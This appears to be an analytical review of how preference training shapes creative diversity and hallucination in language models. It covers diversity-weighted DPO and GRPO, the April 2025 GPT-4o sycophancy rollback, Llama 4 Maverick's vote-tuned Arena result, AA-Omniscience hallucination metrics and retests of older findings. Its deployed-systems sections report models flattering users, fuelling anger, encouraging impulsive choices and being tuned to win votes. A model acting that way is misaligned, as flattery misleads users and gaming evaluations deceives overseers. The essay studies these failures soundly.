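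Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request score as similar on this scale even when their ideas differ. Using answers that Jiang's team had shared, they compared only pairs that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify the ideas, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of the original paper's tests. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

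In a new test, 15 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of their answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a matched sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also tried rewording the request on 12 topics. Telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery made the answers measurably more varied. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the measured variety may have been in wording rather than ideas.

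*Artificial Hivemind* also tested whether reward models can judge open-ended answers. Twenty-five people rated each answer, compared with three to five in HelpSteer3. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models handle differences in taste badly. Part of the drop is probably statistical, because when answers have nearly equal average ratings, there is little variation for any score to follow. This is still a problem in practice, because training with a low β magnifies small differences in score, including meaningless ones.

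### Giving more weight to unusual answers

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the preference pairs but make some count for more. They measure the preferred answer's deviation, which is how much it differs from other answers to the same prompt, and multiply the ordinary DPO loss by it:

loss = deviation · DPO loss

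If a preferred river metaphor has a deviation of 0.2 and a preferred thief metaphor 0.6, the pair with the thief metaphor counts three times as much. The labels stay the same, so an answer that raters rejected gets no benefit from being strange.

The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the texts became 23% more diverse, while quality fell by 5% on a score derived from Reddit. For a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, whereas the modified Llama-3.1-8B also wrote about bear princes and an underwater kingdom. This example illustrates the method's aim, but it is a poor measure of the method's effect because the base models differ.

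Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities:

loss = (λ₁ · diversity + λ₂ · novelty + λ₃ · surprise + λ₄ · quality) · DPO loss

Each score describes the preferred answer and runs from 0 to 1, and each λ sets how much its score counts. Diversity is measured like deviation. Novelty compares the range of meanings among an answer's words with the range in other answers. Surprise is how improbable the text is under another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. With every λ at 1, a preferred answer that scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 has a weight of 2.6.

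The researchers assembled more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as finding unusual uses for an object. At least two people had scored each response. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 42,058 pairs of English responses, in which the response rated more creative was preferred.

Ordinary DPO on these pairs produced more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o and the other commercial models. Most of the weighted versions increased these properties further. Adding the quality term raised quality but reduced whichever creative property the model was trained for.

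In a blind test, people compared the creativity of sentence completions. The version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, including GPT-4o, and adding quality to the weighting made it slightly less successful. But the test used only four prompts, and its 320 comparisons were spread over 20 pairings of models. With about 16 comparisons per pairing, a result of 11 wins to 5 could easily be luck.

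The claim that quality hardly suffered needs more caution. The main test measured quality with a reward model trained on the same creativity preferences, so it may have partly measured creativity again. On NoveltyBench, an outside test, the weighted models were more novel than the SFT model but scored somewhat lower on quality. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless requests. Some of their data came from tests of malevolent creativity, in which people invent ways to do harm.

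The surprise score would be risky on factual questions. A language model that correctly answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia would give "Sydney" a higher surprise score. If a rater wrongly preferred "Sydney", the surprise term would give that mistake extra weight.

### Scoring a group of answers together

Both weighted methods compare an answer with others in a fixed dataset, so the model could learn one unusual metaphor and repeat it to everyone without penalty. Online training can compare the model's current answers with each other. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses a version of GRPO that multiplies each answer's quality by its difference from the rest of its group.

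Suppose three of four answers compare time to a river, and each scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for diversity. The fourth compares time to a thief and scores 0.7 for both. Multiplying the scores gives each river answer a reward of 0.18 and the thief answer a reward of 0.49, so training makes the thief metaphor more likely. If river metaphors became rare, their reward would rise. A reward that scores each answer on its own can't penalize sameness in this way.

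The same reward could reduce accuracy. If three answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney", the wrong answer gets the higher diversity score. Multiplying that score by a quality score prevents harm only if the false answer's quality score is low enough. A developer would need to limit the diversity reward to prompts with several acceptable answers, much as FLAME uses fact-checking only for prompts that need it.

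*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes another way to score the quality and variety of a group of responses together. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses diversity to choose the preference pairs, and reports gains in both reward and variety on creative tasks. But stories can differ in wording and still follow the same pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the way emotions develop in stories and the kinds of openings they have still became more uniform after training designed to preserve diversity.

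### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, suggested that hallucination might be a source of creativity. If so, suppressing it could make a model less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested this with three methods that change how a trained model answers without training it further.

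The researchers tested three methods. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa subtracts the word predictions of an early layer from those of the final layer. The third method adds retrieved documents to the prompt. The researchers used models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters for programming problems and three of the smaller ones for stories. They measured creativity in programming by the use of techniques absent from a set of human solutions, and in stories by the share of word sequences that didn't repeat.

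Verification increased story diversity by about 5% to 8% in two Llama models and 2% in Mistral-7B. DoLa reduced it by up to about 8% in the smaller Llama and by 2% to 3% in the other two models. Retrieved documents, which the researchers tried only on programming, had no consistent effect. No method much changed the share of programs that were correct and followed the rules, or the combined score for how coherent the stories were and how well they followed instructions.

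These results suggest that factual safeguards don't always suppress creativity. However, Banerjee and colleagues report no measure of hallucination, so we don't know whether the methods made these models more accurate. Verification may also have added variety simply by making the model revise its text. A story can also have few repeated phrases without being interesting.

Other evidence suggests that variety and correctness can coexist. On questions with at least 20 right answers, such as "Name a US state", asking models for answers with probabilities made them cover more of the possibilities, and nearly all their answers were still correct. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) used supervised training to restore some of a base model's creativity. People rated the resulting model's stories as more creative than the ordinary post-trained models' in 70.3% of cases. GRPO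 on mathematics also led to a score about 5 points higher on the MATH benchmark when it started from the more creative model, probably because more varied answers gave GRPO more differences in score to learn from.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can give more interesting factual answers without inventing things. The LaMDA and rubric experiments came closest, but neither measured interest and accuracy in the same answers. No published experiment seems to train a model on preferences, ask people how interesting its factual answers are, and check the claims in those same answers. Stories can't substitute for factual answers in such an experiment, because invented details are errors in a biography but not in a story.

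## What deployed systems show

Chatbots in public use answer far more people than any experiment could recruit, so they can reveal faults that a test on 50 prompts would miss. They are much less useful for finding causes, because companies change many things between versions and rarely publish how they trained a model. When a new chatbot invents fewer facts, the reason could be a better reward, a larger model, fresher data or all three. The best-documented case is a failure for which OpenAI publicly explained what it thought had gone wrong.

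### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training with several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they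 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse.

Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged, because each reward's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 0.8 higher on predicted thumbs-up. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.24. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.15, and training with a low β would magnify that lead.

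OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal. The case is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the controlled experiments, though it is consistent with the modest preference for agreement in public rating data. Thumbs may also be a worse signal than ordinary comparisons between replies. A user who asks about a bad business plan sees only one reply, so they rate an assessment of their own idea without a candid alternative to compare it with. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

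OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the update. The user trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on those measures whether or not its advice has got worse.

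OpenAI similarly measured hallucination mostly to track progress, not to decide whether a model could be released. After the withdrawal, the company said it would treat hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither account gives figures for factual accuracy, so we don't know whether the flattering version also made more false claims about the world.

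### Leaderboards built on votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to its visitors' votes. Since August 2024, it has also offered a ranking with "style control", which adds a term for the visible differences between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w · d)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, d contains the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, and w measures how much each difference sways voters. Arena estimates s and w together from the votes. It expresses each difference as a proportion of the two answers' total, so a 600-word answer against a 200-word one has a length difference of (600 − 200)/(600 + 200) = 0.5.

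Suppose the weight on length were 0.6 (an invented figure) and one model's answers were three times as long as its rival's. The extra length would add 0.3 to the model's log-odds of winning, so if it won 57% of votes, the two models would get the same controlled score. When Arena introduced the method, length mattered much more than the other three style features. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

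Like other adjustments for length, style control may undervalue answers that are long because they are complete. Anything it doesn't measure also still affects the score, including jokes, emojis, flattery, a confident tone and errors that the voter missed.

Llama 4 Maverick showed this limit in April 2025. Meta announced the model with an Arena score of 1417, which put it second. The version tested was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one developers could download. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which many of its answers were long, cheerful and full of emojis. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and Arena changed its rules. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

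Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so most of the gap to 32nd place must have come from things other than length and markdown. Meta didn't publish how the two versions differed, so some of the gap may have been real quality. The episode is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win many more votes, and that correcting for a few visible features won't undo the effect. It is weak evidence about factual accuracy, because Arena's voters don't have to check facts.

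### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

The most useful current figures on hallucination come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark. An automated agent writes short factual questions from reliable sources, and people review the questions. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Models answer each question once, without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The benchmark therefore tests memory, and a model may do better in a product that can search the web.

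Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. The net score is, in effect, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer costs nothing. The third is

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half its answers were wrong.

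The hallucination rate can also rise without the model making more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 10 wrong, but the rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%. So the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

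The table below lists the current leader and three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The approximate values are derived from the published ones. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
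| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable has the best net score, but its hallucination rate is 14 times Argon's. Which of the two is more reliable depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The net score subtracts one point for each mistake. With the penalty of 3 that Kalai and colleagues used, Fable, Carbon and Argon would all score a little over 40, and Opus about 13. With a penalty of 9, Argon would lead with about 29, Carbon would score about 16, and Fable would fall to about −29. These scores are recalculated from the same answers, and a model told about the heavier penalty might decline to answer more often.

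### Checking some widely quoted rates

*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a personal blog post, gave hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5. It took these rates from the AA-Omniscience leaderboard and explained the denominator correctly, but they are second-hand and come from the benchmark's first version, so they shouldn't be set beside the figures in the table. The 86% is also less alarming than it sounds, because it leaves out the questions GPT-5.5 answered correctly. An earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions right at its highest setting. If both figures describe the same setting, it answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly.

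The post argues that bigger models hallucinate more because they learn to always give an answer. But the models it compares come from different companies and were trained differently, so size may have little to do with the difference. A low hallucination rate also does not show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

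In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Carbon only at its medium reasoning setting, and 11% at the high setting. Both rates are shares of the questions Carbon failed to answer correctly, so the shares of all questions are smaller. The rate differs between settings without any change in training, so it is easy to read too much into any one rate.

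Hallucination rates also depend on the version of the benchmark. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A month later, on version 1.1, Argon's rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average. Some of Argon's earlier "errors" may have been reasonable answers to faulty questions, which would matter much more for a model that makes few real errors.

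Models have still improved greatly. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025) in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. All four models in the table now give several times as many right answers as wrong ones on a version of the benchmark without the easiest questions.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from preference training. In September, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly, 5 percentage points below Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 below Astra, but it was much more likely than Astra to say that it didn't know. Training that rewards abstention above a wrong answer can produce this pattern, as TruthRL did in a small model. Supervised examples of "I don't know" or an instruction to be cautious could also produce it, and a benchmark score doesn't show which of these was the cause.

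Developers now have more reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. For a model with Carbon's results at the high setting, one more guess raises the Index only if it is more than about 58% likely to be right. Under the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, any guess would help. But the incentive is wrong for a model like Fable, which knows most of the answers and declines few questions. If it correctly answered a question that it would otherwise have declined, the denominator of its hallucination rate would shrink, and the rate would rise enough to lower its Index slightly.

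### Fewer invented references, more tailored praise

Invented references are a kind of hallucination that anyone can check. In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reused the prompts and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented citations is at or close to zero.

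This was one of 50 widely cited findings that the two Stanford researchers retested. They ran each original set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of the effect. They classed a finding as expired if the trend had fallen to 20% or less of the original effect by 30 September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
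| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The findings that no longer hold are mostly about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that persist or have grown are mostly about preferences and judgement. Models still hallucinate errors in specialised fields and names of software packages, though less than before.

Gubailovsky (2026) reported the study in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* under a headline that translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more". The claim about flattery is overstated. Newer models do tailor their praise more to what the user has said they like, but six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. Newer models seem better at standing by a fact but worse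 at giving an independent opinion of someone's work.

Developers may have improved the rewards that a program can check while still relying on approval for the rest, which would explain that split. For example, a program can search for a reference to see whether it exists, but it has no comparable way to check how much praise a poem deserves. Queen and Zou didn't test this explanation, and the split could also arise because newer models know more and reason for longer. The prompts were also well known, so developers may have trained against some of these faults directly. If so, the same faults could remain in less familiar forms.

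Queen and Zou also retested two known biases of language models used as judges. The models' preference for longer answers has weakened, but their preference for their own writing has grown.

Even if models make fewer errors per answer, the total number of errors can grow as people use them more. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use, with a conservatively estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone. These references were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI help, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Many of the researchers who wrote these papers probably used older models than the ones Queen and Zou found to be nearly free of this error, so the number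 may fall. But if the error rate dropped to a tenth while people asked for 20 times as many references, the total would double.
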